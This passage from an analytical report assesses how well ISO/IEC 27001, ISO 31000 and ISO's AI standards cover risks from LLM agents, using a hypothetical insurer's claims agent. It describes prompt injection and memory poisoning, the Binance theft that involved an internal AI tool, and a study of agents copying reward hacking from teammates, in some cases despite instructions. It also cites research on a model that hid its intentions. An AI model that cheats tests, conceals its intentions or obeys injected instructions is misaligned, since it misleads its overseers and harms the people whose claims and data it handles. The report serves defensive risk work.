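Monitoring is harder still when an agent does too little. Suppose the insurer's agent checks long, rambling claims less thoroughly than short ones, and nothing in its notes shows this. Access controls would not help, because they restrict what an agent can do and this agent stays within its permissions. The insurer would have to compare the quality of the agent's work across types of claim.

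Once the insurer knows that something is wrong, the incident response controls apply fairly well to the agent at first. Staff can suspend its account within minutes if they have planned for it (A.5.24). OpenAI's handling of its long-running model also resembles responding to an incident (A.5.26) and learning from it (A.5.27).

Cleaning up after an attack is harder with an agent than with an infected laptop. On a laptop, staff can delete the malicious program or reinstall everything. An agent that has followed a hidden instruction may contain no malicious program, but it may have stored a false note and used it in later claims. Chu cites an attack that planted false entries in agents' memories using only ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%. If staff restart the agent without clearing its memory, the false note remains. They also have to find every claim the note influenced, perhaps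 from weeks earlier.

A.5.28 requires the insurer to collect and preserve evidence. Investigators may not be able to reproduce the failure by running the same email again, because the output may differ and the provider may have withdrawn that model version. They need the original input, the notes the agent consulted, the model version and a record of each action. The logging control (A.8.15) covers "relevant events", which can include all of these, but the log will contain them only if somebody decided beforehand that they were relevant.

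### Cheating that spreads between agents

The insurer may eventually use a team of agents that read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether such agents pick up cheating from each other. The 17 preregistered experiments used six models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once per round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

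When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. This reduced later cheating, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, or they may simply learn a working method from the record, which would explain why they also copied rejected cheats.

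Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to an insurer. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 14 of the 17 used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The cheating also didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

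Something similar could still happen in claims work. Suppose the claims software rejects any payment that lacks a damage code, and no code exists for damage by martens. An agent enters "burst pipe" to get a valid claim through, the software accepts it, and the other agents find the entry in their shared notes.

A risk register kept asset by asset would probably not reveal this. An assessor who tested one of ten agents alone and found a 7% cheating rate would expect fewer than one of the other nine to cheat on a given task. If all nine had seen an accepted cheat, the expected number would be eight or nine at Vaid's 94% rate. The risk depends on what the agents show each other, and a register with one entry per agent has no obvious place to record that.

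Koutidis and colleagues found a similar gap when they prepared a risk register for SEUXDR. They divided the product into four components and searched each for threats, using three established methods in total. None of the methods covered risks specific to the language model, such as unsafe autonomous actions and drift, so the team took these from a separate list of AI controls. The finished register included an entry for "emergent properties", rated critical.

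ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't require a register of this kind. Clause 6.1.2 lets an organization choose its method, and ISO/IEC 27005, the companion guidance on risk, also describes starting from events instead of assets. The insurer could begin with the event "a wrong entry spreads through the team" and work out which agents, notes and software it involves, but only if someone has thought of that event.

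### Screening, training and discipline

Annex A has eight controls for people, some of which have a rough equivalent for agents that do people's work.

Screening (A.6.1) would mean testing the agent and reading the provider's safety reports before giving it access. A background check on a new employee stays useful because the insurer hires the same person it checked, but the insurer would have to screen its agent again whenever the model, instructions or tools changed.

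Training (A.6.3) corresponds partly to the provider's training and partly to the insurer's instructions. Instructions are easy to write and worth having, but some agents in Vaid's experiments cheated even though all had been told not to. One sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, even encouraged cheating. Of the 68 agents that worked alone and were given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that worked in teams without it and with an empty record.

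The disciplinary process (A.6.4) is the hardest to transfer to agents. The threat of losing their jobs deters some employees. The insurer can suspend an agent, but the next copy starts with the same weights. Providers can penalise bad behaviour during training, although Vaid cites research in which a model trained this way kept cheating and learned to hide its intentions. The insurer can still hold the employee who owns the agent responsible for its permissions and supervision.

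The reporting control (A.6.8) may carry over best to AI agents. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about the faulty test. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. An insurer with several agents should therefore give them a way to report problems, and deal with the reports before its software accepts the work.

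People controls don't always work on people either. Roberts reports in *North Korea used LinkedIn, fake job interviews to trick Binance engineer* (2026) that Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, doesn't allow employees to keep LinkedIn profiles unless they have a public-facing role. Hackers still used LinkedIn to reach one of its engineers.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, an accusation that North Korea rejected.

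The hackers had begun preparing in June, when an engineer on the wallet infrastructure team installed a tampered program. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to run malicious code on a company computer as part of a job interview.

On 20 October, the hackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026). One of the two was the engineer from June, whose computer held a token, a kind of digital key, for deploying software. Nine days later, the hackers deployed their own software and gained access to the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets. They moved 233 million units of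 the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes, according to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026).

It is unclear exactly what the AI tool did. The hackers may have fed it instructions that made it use its own permissions for them, which would be the insurer's problem on a much larger scale. Or they may have used it as the engineer could have, with only his login. Identity controls are much better suited to the second kind of attack.

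Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the attack was the victim's AI, not any AI the attacker had. The other steps were a tampered program, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, none of which needed a model. Segal also calls this the first large publicly known incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

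If Segal is right, Binance could have stopped the theft in several places without any controls made for AI. Segal suggests running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a temporary computer simulated in software. In *Binance hack reveals crypto's uphill battle against hackers* (2026), Jonathan Alexander of the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin asks why exchanges don't have circuit breakers, which would halt large transfers automatically. Binance had four minutes to react, so an automatic limit is more realistic than an employee's approval. Cabral reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) that after the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers.

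In December 2023, Binance announced that it had obtained ISO/IEC 27001 certification in France, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Turkey during the previous year, and Binance Bahrain has also announced a renewal. U.Today's *Crypto Exchange Binance Conducts SOC 2 Type II Audit* (2023) reports a separate security audit of the global platform. But a certificate applies only to a stated scope. It is unclear whether any of Binance's certificates covered the AI tool or the signing service in October 2026, so the theft is weak evidence against the standard.

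### Is an agent just another privileged identity?

Many security specialists would object that companies already know how to manage powerful accounts, and that an agent is another one. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* makes this case. It recommends that every agent have an owner, a purpose, limited access and an end date. An agent's credentials should expire quickly, its authority should be narrower than that of the person it works for, and staff should be able to withdraw its permissions at once instead of waiting for a quarterly review. The article draws on a US framework and on ISO's management standard for AI, but it calls the measures "familiar controls", and they fit easily under A.5.16, A.5.18 and A.8.2 of ISO/IEC 27001.

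This view is right about a large share of the failures. An insurer that followed the advice would have no shared accounts and no forgotten agents with access to medical files. The car claims would have stopped at the limits set for the employee who started the chain. If the engineer's token at Binance had had narrower permissions, the hackers would have needed another way to reach the signing service.

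In the flooded basement case, however, the insurer can give the agent its own account, a conscientious owner, fresh credentials and access to only one customer's file, and the agent can still pay €480 for a burst pipe that never existed. The article recommends watching for behaviour outside an agent's normal scope, but this payment is well within it. Strict identity management also doesn't stop the same email from deceiving two checkers, or agents with properly managed accounts from copying each other's cheating when they work as a team.

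Defenders can reply that human insiders misuse legitimate permissions too, and that companies manage this risk by limiting the possible loss. If the insurer's payment system allowed only one automatic payment per policy per year, a fraudster could take at most €500 from each policy, however cleverly they worded the email. This control works well because each payment is small, and the insurer may reasonably accept the remaining risk. But an agent that can send out medical records or deploy software next to a wallet-signing service may need only one permitted action to do most of the damage.

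## What have published gap analyses found?

A gap analysis compares a standard with a list of risks or requirements to find what the standard leaves out. Published analyses mostly agree that ISO/IEC 27001 is useful for AI systems but incomplete. Their scores are much less reliable than this conclusion, because they depend on which risks the researchers listed and how generously they interpreted the standard. No published study appears to have tested ISO 31000 empirically on language models or agents.

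### Do software standards carry over to AI?

In March 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) compared existing and planned standards with the security needs of AI, mainly machine learning. It gave a judgement but no scores.

ENISA distinguishes two senses of AI cybersecurity. The narrow sense is protecting an AI system's components, data and processes against attacks on their confidentiality, integrity and availability. The broad sense adds data quality, human oversight, robustness, accuracy, explainability, transparency and traceability. The insurer's false 60-day deadline is outside the narrow sense, because no attack caused it, but it is a failure of accuracy in the broad sense. ENISA mainly uses the narrow sense but considers the two closely linked. For example, someone who oversees a system may notice odd behaviour caused by an attack.

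The agency mainly argues that AI is essentially software, so security measures for software can also work for AI, given guidance on how to apply them. It gives the example of data poisoning, which is a form of data manipulation. Quality standards already deal with manipulation, but their measures would not mention poisoned training data. On this view, ISO/IEC 27001 mostly needs accompanying guidance.

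This is convincing for a stolen weights file or a tampered training folder. It is less convincing for prompt injection, because language models have no equivalent of the reliable fix for SQL injection. ENISA's table of example attacks includes model theft, poisoning and inputs designed to slow a model down, but not prompt injection. The analysis also dates from before companies commonly used agents.

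ENISA listed several limits to its argument, and most of them still apply to ISO/IEC 27001. An organisation complies with the standard as a whole, but choosing the right security measures requires analysing each system. Existing standards largely didn't address the traceability of data and AI components, and Annex A still doesn't. They also didn't fully reflect how machine learning behaves. A model will sometimes be wrong, it accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, and a small change in the input can greatly change the output.

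Another limit was the state of research. A system that retrains itself on data from its own use would need continuous checks of that data and continuous risk assessment, and perhaps continuous certification. ENISA considered this possible in principle but still a research problem. The insurer's agent presents much the same difficulty because it stores notes from past claims, even though its weights stay fixed.

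Some of the guidance that ENISA wanted now exists. ISO/IEC 27090 was at an early drafting stage in 2023 and was published in October 2026. One overview listed more than 250 documents on AI standardisation, but ENISA found it almost impossible to access their contents, especially those of drafts. Unpublished drafts may therefore have been about to fill some of the gaps it identified.

### Pass or fail in seven areas

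In *From COBIT to ISO 42001*, McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues (2024) assessed ISO/IEC 27001 directly and compared it with ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO's management standard for AI), COBIT 2019 (a framework for governing a company's IT) and version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) from NIST, the US standards agency.

The researchers divided security work into seven areas and matched each with risks from LLMs:

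- process automation, with misleading content;
- real-time analysis, with bias, unpredictability and delays;
- data security, with leaks and deceptive images;
- monitoring and auditing, with outdated training data;
- incident response, with wrongly classified incidents;
- security training for staff, with distorted facts and profiling;
- policy and compliance checks, with new rules that don't comply.

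In each area, a framework could pass or fail on three questions: whether it accommodates useful LLM applications, whether it addresses the risks, and whether it is ready for the EU AI Act. The journal version gives these totals.

| Framework | Opportunities | Risks | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | 7/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | 7/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| COBIT 2019 | 6/7 | 2/7 | 6/7 |
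| NIST CSF 2.0 | 5/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 |

On risks, ISO/IEC 27001 passed only for staff training and for policy and compliance checks. All four frameworks failed on misleading content, which McIntosh and colleagues call a common weakness. This is probably their most solid finding, and it is consistent with the case of the false deadline.

The seven areas mostly describe an LLM that helps a security team, for example by sorting incidents or drafting policies. The listed risks do not include prompt injection, data poisoning or an agent that makes payments. A reader could therefore learn little about the insurer's claims agent, even from a score of 7/7.

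### How far can the scores be trusted?

McIntosh and colleagues read ISO/IEC 27001 more generously for opportunities than for risks. They give it 7/7 for opportunities, although it doesn't mention LLMs, because its general wording can accommodate them. For risks, they usually mark it down for the same general wording. The incident controls fail because they don't directly address misclassification by an LLM, but the training controls pass even though the researchers acknowledge that these have no explicit LLM content either. A consistent reader could give the standard 0/7 for risks by being strict, or close to 7/7 by being generous.

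The researchers used pass-or-fail verdicts to avoid the "false precision" of a numerical score for such abstract documents. But they then added up the passes, which produces a numerical score anyway. One changed verdict moves the total by 14 percentage points, and a failure in data security counts as much as one in staff training.

Some of the totals in the journal's table are also wrong. NIST's framework has one pass for risks but a total of 2/7 (the February 2024 preprint by McIntosh and colleagues had 1/7), and four passes for opportunities but a total of 5/7. ISO/IEC 42001 has three passes for the AI Act but a total of 4/7. A tick may be missing, because its compliance checks are praised in the text but marked as a fail in the table. The totals for ISO/IEC 27001 add up.

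A more serious problem is that the researchers may have used the wrong edition. They name ISO/IEC 27001:2022 but cite A.16.1 for incidents and A.18.1 for compliance. Annex A of the 2022 edition runs only from A.5 to A.8, and Darapaneni and colleagues correctly place its incident controls at A.5.24 to A.5.28. The higher numbers come from the 2013 edition. The researchers also cite A.7.2 for security training, but in the 2022 edition that control covers physical entry to buildings. The journal version, published in June 2024, repeats the numbers from the preprint.

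This may be only a labelling mistake, since most of the 2013 controls survive in some form. But if the researchers worked from the 2013 text, they may have marked ISO/IEC 27001 down for lacking controls that the 2022 edition contains. The 11 controls added in 2022 include data leakage prevention (A.8.12) and monitoring for anomalous behaviour (A.8.16), and both are relevant to areas where the researchers gave the standard a failing grade.

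The study's checking procedure didn't prevent any of this. The researchers gave their conclusions and extracts from the frameworks to two language models, ChatGPT-4 and Claude. If either model disagreed, the researchers restarted the analysis, even if the objection looked like a hallucination. Once both models agreed, two human experts reviewed the result.

Repeating a check until it succeeds makes success less informative. Suppose each model has an independent 20% chance of accepting a wrong conclusion in each round. Both would accept it in 4% of rounds, but the chance that both accept it in at least one of ten rounds is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%. Restarting helps if the researchers correct their mistakes in between, but here the old control numbers remained after the checks by both models and both experts, and after the revision for the journal.

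Models are much better now than in 2024, and a current one might well have noticed the numbering, but they still need supervision in this kind of work. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compares models' risk ratings with those of security professionals and recommends that skilled people validate the models' suggestions.

### Are AI-specific frameworks any better?

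If ISO/IEC 27001 has gaps because it is general, frameworks written for AI may have fewer. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) examined three of these: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the UK data protection regulator's toolkit on AI and data protection, and ALTAI, the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI. The paper didn't examine ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO 31000, although it based its risk scoring partly on ISO 31000.

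Five researchers read the frameworks line by line between May 2023 and May 2024. They looked for "security concerns", meaning advice that could weaken security if followed as written. For example, the UK toolkit suggests mapping data flows but doesn't require it, and NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them. The team found 136 concerns and rated each for probability and severity. Four outside experts reviewed a selection, and the team kept each of these only if at least three experts supported it.

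The researchers worked independently before comparing findings, and their agreement was high, at 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The largest group of concerns, 60 of the 136, involved processes that the frameworks didn't define clearly enough. Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 has much the same weakness.

Madhavan and colleagues report that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed, but this headline result is much weaker than it sounds. They calculated the figure by dividing the number of concerns they rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns they found in the framework. It measures how serious those concerns are on average, not what share of AI risks the framework fails to address, and it does not account for the risks the framework handles well.

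The formula can give a framework a worse score after it improves. Suppose a framework has ten concerns, seven of them serious, so it scores 70%. If its publisher corrects two of the minor ones, seven of the remaining eight are serious, and the "unaddressed" share rises to 87.5%.

The published percentages also don't match the paper's own counts.

| Framework | Concerns | High or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
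|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

The three frameworks are almost equal under this calculation, so the ranking disappears. The counts come from the February 2025 version of the paper. Madhavan and colleagues revised it that July but kept the figures of 69.23% and 80% in the abstract.

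The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check for concerns they had missed. They also note that the UK toolkit and ALTAI were never meant to be security standards, and their criticism is of companies that use such documents that way.

In the most recent comparison for agents, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 AI security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. Scores ranged from 1 to 3, with 2 as the minimum for coverage. Non-determinism had the lowest average of the nine categories, at 1.231. If every score is a whole number, frameworks reached the minimum in only 12% to 23% of cases in that category, depending on how many of the scores above 1 were 2s and how many were 3s.

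This result fits the earlier finding that standards barely cover outputs that vary, but it is partly a result of the method. The team used generative AI to list the threats and told it to explain why each one differed from risks already documented for single models, because they wanted to avoid repeating what NIST's publications had covered. Leaving out well-documented threats makes existing frameworks look worse than they would against a complete list.

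The findings also call for caution because a single certified professional did the first expert review and the survey of the literature on each threat was still under way. Nguyen and colleagues also report that the best framework, from the software security group OWASP, covers 65.3% of the threats overall, and that no framework covers a majority of any category. These statements can't both be true under the same definition of coverage, since a framework that covers 65.3% of all threats must cover a majority of at least one category.

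### Has anyone tested ISO 31000?

The review by Ziosi and colleagues follows the ISO 31000 process and is the closest study to a test of the standard. However, it draws on published literature and did not observe whether using ISO 31000 helped risk managers find or rate a risk. To keep the review manageable, it also leaves out monitoring and review, communication, and record-keeping. Monitoring is perhaps the part of ISO 31000 that matters most for an agent that changes after approval.

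Ziosi and colleagues warn that a stage may have few listed open problems because researchers understand it too poorly to identify them. The same caution applies to gap analyses. A standard may have few recorded gaps because few people have read it carefully.

ISO 31000 would be hard to score in the usual way because the result would depend on the criterion. An analyst could give it nearly full marks if the only test were whether a risk is in scope, but would have to give it zero if the test required a specific safeguard.

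### One agent, five percentages

A coverage percentage depends heavily on which risks the analyst lists, because the number of listed risks is the denominator. Suppose a consultant lists 20 risks for the insurer's claims agent and decides whether Annex A has an adequate control for each.

Of the 20 risks, ten are conventional, such as stolen passwords and lost backups, and Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 adequately covers nine of them. Six are attacks on the model, including prompt injection and poisoning, and Annex A adequately covers two. The other four are harms that occur without an attacker, such as false deadlines and unfair refusals, and Annex A adequately covers none. Five of the nine risks without adequate cover, including prompt injection, have a control that partly helps.

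| What the consultant counts | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional risks only | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| All risks, with partial cover counted as cover | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| All risks | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| All risks, with prompt injection split into five (email, attachment, photo, web page, stored note) | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| Only attacks on the model and harms without an attacker | 2 of 10 | 20% |

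Although the consultant's opinion of each risk is the same in every row, a certified company could accurately quote the 90% and a firm selling AI security products could accurately quote the 20%. None of the percentages is weighted by how much each risk could cost. If prompt injection caused most of the insurer's losses, covering the other 19 of the 20 risks would leave most of those losses unaddressed.

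Mappings between standards have a similar weakness, including the one the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, made for its AI controls. Dhiman argues that tables matching one framework's controls to another's can mislead, because the documents may differ in legal status, what they govern and what they mean by risk. Matched controls deal with the same subject, but a company that meets one may not have done enough to meet the other.

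### What would a sound gap analysis need?

The analyst should settle the list of risks before reading the standard, and take it from a source with no stake in the result, such as a public record of AI incidents. Incident records are biased towards failures that somebody noticed, so the analyst would have to add risks from research and list them separately. Publishing the judgment on whether the standard covers each risk matters more than publishing a total, because readers can then exclude the risks that don't concern them.

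A gap analysis should give separate verdicts on scope, assessment, controls and assurance, and quote the current wording of the relevant clause or control for each. Checking the current wording would have exposed the old numbering. At least two reviewers should reach their verdicts independently, as the researchers did in the audit of the three AI frameworks. Someone could estimate how much the reviewers overlook by adding a few known gaps to a test document and counting how many they find.

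Even a careful reading of Annex A can't settle the matter, because clause 6.1.3 allows an organisation to take controls from any source. None of these studies investigated how certified companies use that freedom. Researchers could request the risk registers and statements of applicability of 100 randomly chosen certified companies that use AI agents, and count how many include prompt injection. This sample would estimate the share to within about ten percentage points, provided that the companies with the worst registers didn't refuse to take part.

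A more ambitious study could measure results by having several teams each secure a copy of the same claims agent, half of them using only ISO/IEC 27001 and half using it with an AI supplement. The researchers would then run the same attacks, which no team had seen, against every copy and compare how much money the agents paid out.

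## How far do ISO's own AI standards fill the gaps?

ISO and IEC have published four AI standards that fill some of the gaps. ISO/IEC 42001 specifies a management system that takes account of errors and harm to people, and ISO/IEC 27090 describes attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them. But ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't require a certified company to use either, and none of the four has controls made for AI agents.

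The table applies the four tests of coverage to each standard.

| Standard | Status | Scope | Assessment | Controls | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | Guidance | No wider than ISO 31000 | Lists AI objectives and sources of risk | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Requirements | Adds harm to people and society | Requires assessments of AI risks and impacts | 38, mainly about governance | A certificate |
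| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Guidance | Harm to people and society | Explains how to assess impacts | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090:2026 | Guidance | Attacks on AI systems | Describes attacks and their consequences | Suggests countermeasures | None |

### ISO/IEC 23894 and the search for risks

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000 to AI. Organisations should use it with the 2018 edition of ISO 31000, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*. ISO/IEC 23894 mainly helps organisations find risks. It lists 11 objectives to consider, such as fairness, robustness and privacy, and seven sources of risk, such as a complex environment, immature technology and the level of automation.

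The level of automation is a useful item on the list for the insurer. When the insurer let an agent pay claims of up to €500, the agent may have used the same model that drafted the letters, so a risk register organised by software might show no change. A risk manager who worked through the list would notice that the employee's check had been removed. The inclusion of fairness is also useful because it gives the insurer a reason to consider an objective it might never have adopted, although the insurer can still decide against it.

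The guidance helps less with rating risks than with finding them, because it leaves the rating method as open as ISO 31000 does.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, including an Annex A and a statement of applicability. Dhiman counts 38 controls under nine objectives. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an online index of the controls, lists the nine subjects as policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties.

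ISO's AI standards help most with mistakes that involve no attacker. ISO/IEC 27001 did not prompt the insurer to check whether its model writes the right deadline in a letter. The ISO/IEC 42001 controls cover validation, human oversight and monitoring for drift, among other subjects, according to *ISO standards for AI* (2024, updated October 2026), a guide by the software consultancy Software Improvement Group. An insurer that adopts these controls has to decide how to check the letters before launch and how to watch for new errors afterwards.

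ISO/IEC 42001 also includes the control on data provenance (A.7.5) that the insurer needed for its 200,000 training letters. The annexes of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 use the same numbers for different controls. In ISO/IEC 27001, A.7.5 covers fires, floods and other physical threats.

ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on carrying out and documenting the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, including how to record benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse. For the agent that refuses valid claims, the assessment would have to consider the customers who lost money, even if the insurer gained.

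The insurer could still decide to keep the agent. As Dhiman points out, ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves context, contracts or the law to define an unacceptable risk. But the managers would have a written description of the harm on file, so they would find it harder to claim later that they hadn't known.

ISO/IEC 42001 also scored higher than ISO/IEC 27001 on LLM risks in McIntosh and colleagues' rather inconsistent gap analysis. ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the auditors, who issue certificates that typically last three years, with a check every year.

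### Does ISO/IEC 42001 leave security to ISO/IEC 27001?

An anonymous web page, also titled *ISO/IEC 42001*, criticises the standard because it "delegates all technical security controls to ISO 27001", which has no AI-specific controls. If this is right, a company could hold both certificates without either standard pointing it to a defence against prompt injection.

The criticism of ISO/IEC 27001 is correct about Annex A. The criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 also has some support, since security isn't one of that standard's nine subjects. Advisera's *How to integrate ISO 42001 and ISO 27001*, a consultancy's guide, found no identical controls in the two standards, only similar ones, such as a security policy in one and an AI policy in the other. A company that uses both has up to 131 controls to consider, and none mentions prompt injection.

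ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a company to have an information security management system, so "delegates" is too strong. HITRUST's *What about ISO 42001* quotes the standard's introduction, which lets an organisation combine "generally accepted frameworks, other international standards, and its own experience". HITRUST sells an AI security certificate, so it benefits if ISO/IEC 42001 looks incomplete. Still, the quotation suggests that the standard leaves the choice of security measures open, even though ISO/IEC 27001 is the most obvious choice.

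Both standards also require a company to deal with any risk it finds unacceptable, whether or not a control in either annex mentions it. So the claim is right about the two lists of controls but wrong about the requirements. The lists still matter a great deal in practice, because the insurer's AI team could assume that the security team handles prompt injection, and the security team could then look through Annex A and find nothing about it.

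### TVS Sidekick

TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics company, began adding ISO/IEC 42001 to its existing ISMS after building its own AI assistant. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes the project. Three of the six authors work for the company.

Employees ask Sidekick questions in Microsoft Teams. It searches the company's documents and code for the ten most relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer.

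The company's British arm already had an ISMS that followed ISO/IEC 27001, as well as systems for quality, health and safety, and other matters. It compared these with the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, which it sorted into eight groups. Three groups needed particular attention: AI risks, monitoring and measurement, and continual improvement. TVS could build on its existing systems for the rest, such as leadership, roles and training. This suggests that a company with an ISMS can adopt ISO/IEC 42001 without starting again.

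TVS's work in the three areas was still fairly basic by mid-2025. It kept its method of scoring risks by likelihood and impact, and started a library of AI research to keep the assessments up to date. It monitored the number of messages and users, the response time and the length of conversations. To improve the product, it interviewed 24 people in its IT department, 13 of whom found that Sidekick's answers lacked technical detail.

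None of these measurements shows how often Sidekick is wrong, or whether an instruction hidden in a document could mislead it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues present the usage figures as a starting point for later measures of performance and safety. Cybersecurity wasn't one of the three areas, and TVS matched that part of ISO/IEC 42001 to the processes it already ran for ISO/IEC 27001. This approach could leave AI-specific attacks unassessed, although TVS may have had defences that the paper doesn't describe. TVS was still implementing ISO/IEC 42001 at the time, and the paper reports no certificate.

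### What ISO/IEC 27090 adds

Among the supplements, ISO/IEC 27090 comes closest to filling the security gap. It was published on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), and is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems. The same committee, SC 27, is responsible for ISO/IEC 27001.

IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* outlines the standard's contents. Clause 5 covers applying information security to AI. Clause 6 sets out the ways someone can compromise an AI system, and clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with threats and each other. Annex A matches attacks to the assets they affect and to stages in a system's life. Annex B covers AI versions of conventional attacks, and Annex C covers federated machine learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

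The standard describes at least a dozen threats and gives each about a page, which explains how the attack works, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. Data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection are all included. Several others could easily have escaped the insurer's attention:

- Evasion means crafting an input so that the model misjudges it. A customer might alter a photo of flood damage in ways that people can't see, so that the model classifies it as a burst pipe.
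- Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models often complete text they were trained on more readily than new text. An outsider with part of a letter about a woman's surgery could test how readily the insurer's model continues it, and conclude that she made a claim.
- Model inversion means working backwards from a model's answers to reconstruct data that it learned from.
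- Output injection means getting a model to produce text that attacks the next program in line. If the insurer's web page displays the model's answers without checking them, a piece of code in an answer could run in a broker's browser.

The interactions in clause 7 matter because one measure can affect several threats. For example, a limit on questions per account slows both model theft and repeated attempts at prompt injection.

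Software Improvement Group, whose chief AI officer helped write the standard, advises companies to add AI assets, threats and controls to their existing ISMS. To do this, the insurer would go through the threat list for its claims agent, choose countermeasures, and enter them in the statement of applicability as its own controls.

ISO/IEC 27090 describes prompt injection, so an insurer that has never heard of it could now read about it in a document from the same publisher as its certifiable standard, ISO/IEC 27001. An auditor who asks about the subject can cite that document. But ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't refer to ISO/IEC 27090, which costs 204 Swiss francs, and an insurer can conform to the former without buying the latter. Following ISO/IEC 27090 also brings no formal advantage under EU law because, as Nannini and colleagues explain, it gives no presumption of conformity, the legal assumption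 that a company meets the AI Act's requirements if it follows an officially recognised standard.

### Accidents, insiders and other people

Gary Hinson of IsecT, a member of SC 27, thinks ISO/IEC 27090 is too narrow. In Hinson's view, it mainly covers deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely disregards threats from an organisation's own staff and accidents such as design flaws, bugs and power failures. It also covers only threats that concern the owner of an AI system, leaving out those that concern its users or anyone else. In IsecT's post *AI security standard 27090*, written before the standard was published, Hinson adds that it wouldn't specifically cover the severe risks that a panel of over 200 AI experts had assessed for an MIT study.

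Of the ten risks in the insurer's claims work, ISO/IEC 27090 clearly helps with poisoned data, stolen models and data leaks caused by an attacker. It helps with the wrong payment of €480 if a prompt injection caused it, but not if the agent misread the policy. It largely leaves out the other six: an accidental outage, an invented deadline, over-reliance by staff, biased refusals, a family without heating and a customer's fake invoice.

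A standard on security threats can arguably leave out other risks, since ordinary controls already deal with power failures and ISO/IEC 42001 deals with bias and invented facts. The advice on poisoning would mostly apply to employees as well as outsiders, because both would poison the training letters in much the same way. IsecT's *AI security standard at FDIS* (2026) also mentions more than 100 references to other standards, guidance and research, which cover some of what the standard leaves out.

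This answers much of the criticism about harm to third parties, if the insurer also uses ISO/IEC 42001. It answers less of the criticism about accidents. ISO and IEC count human error among the threats to information security, so ISO/IEC 27090 is narrower here than the standard it supplements. A model that puts one customer's medical details in another's letter causes the same loss of confidentiality whether it does so by accident or because an attacker manipulated it.

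Hinson also questions the emphasis on detecting attacks, because some controls, such as showing the model's drafts as plain text, work even if nobody notices the attack.

### Does ISO/IEC 27090 cover agents?

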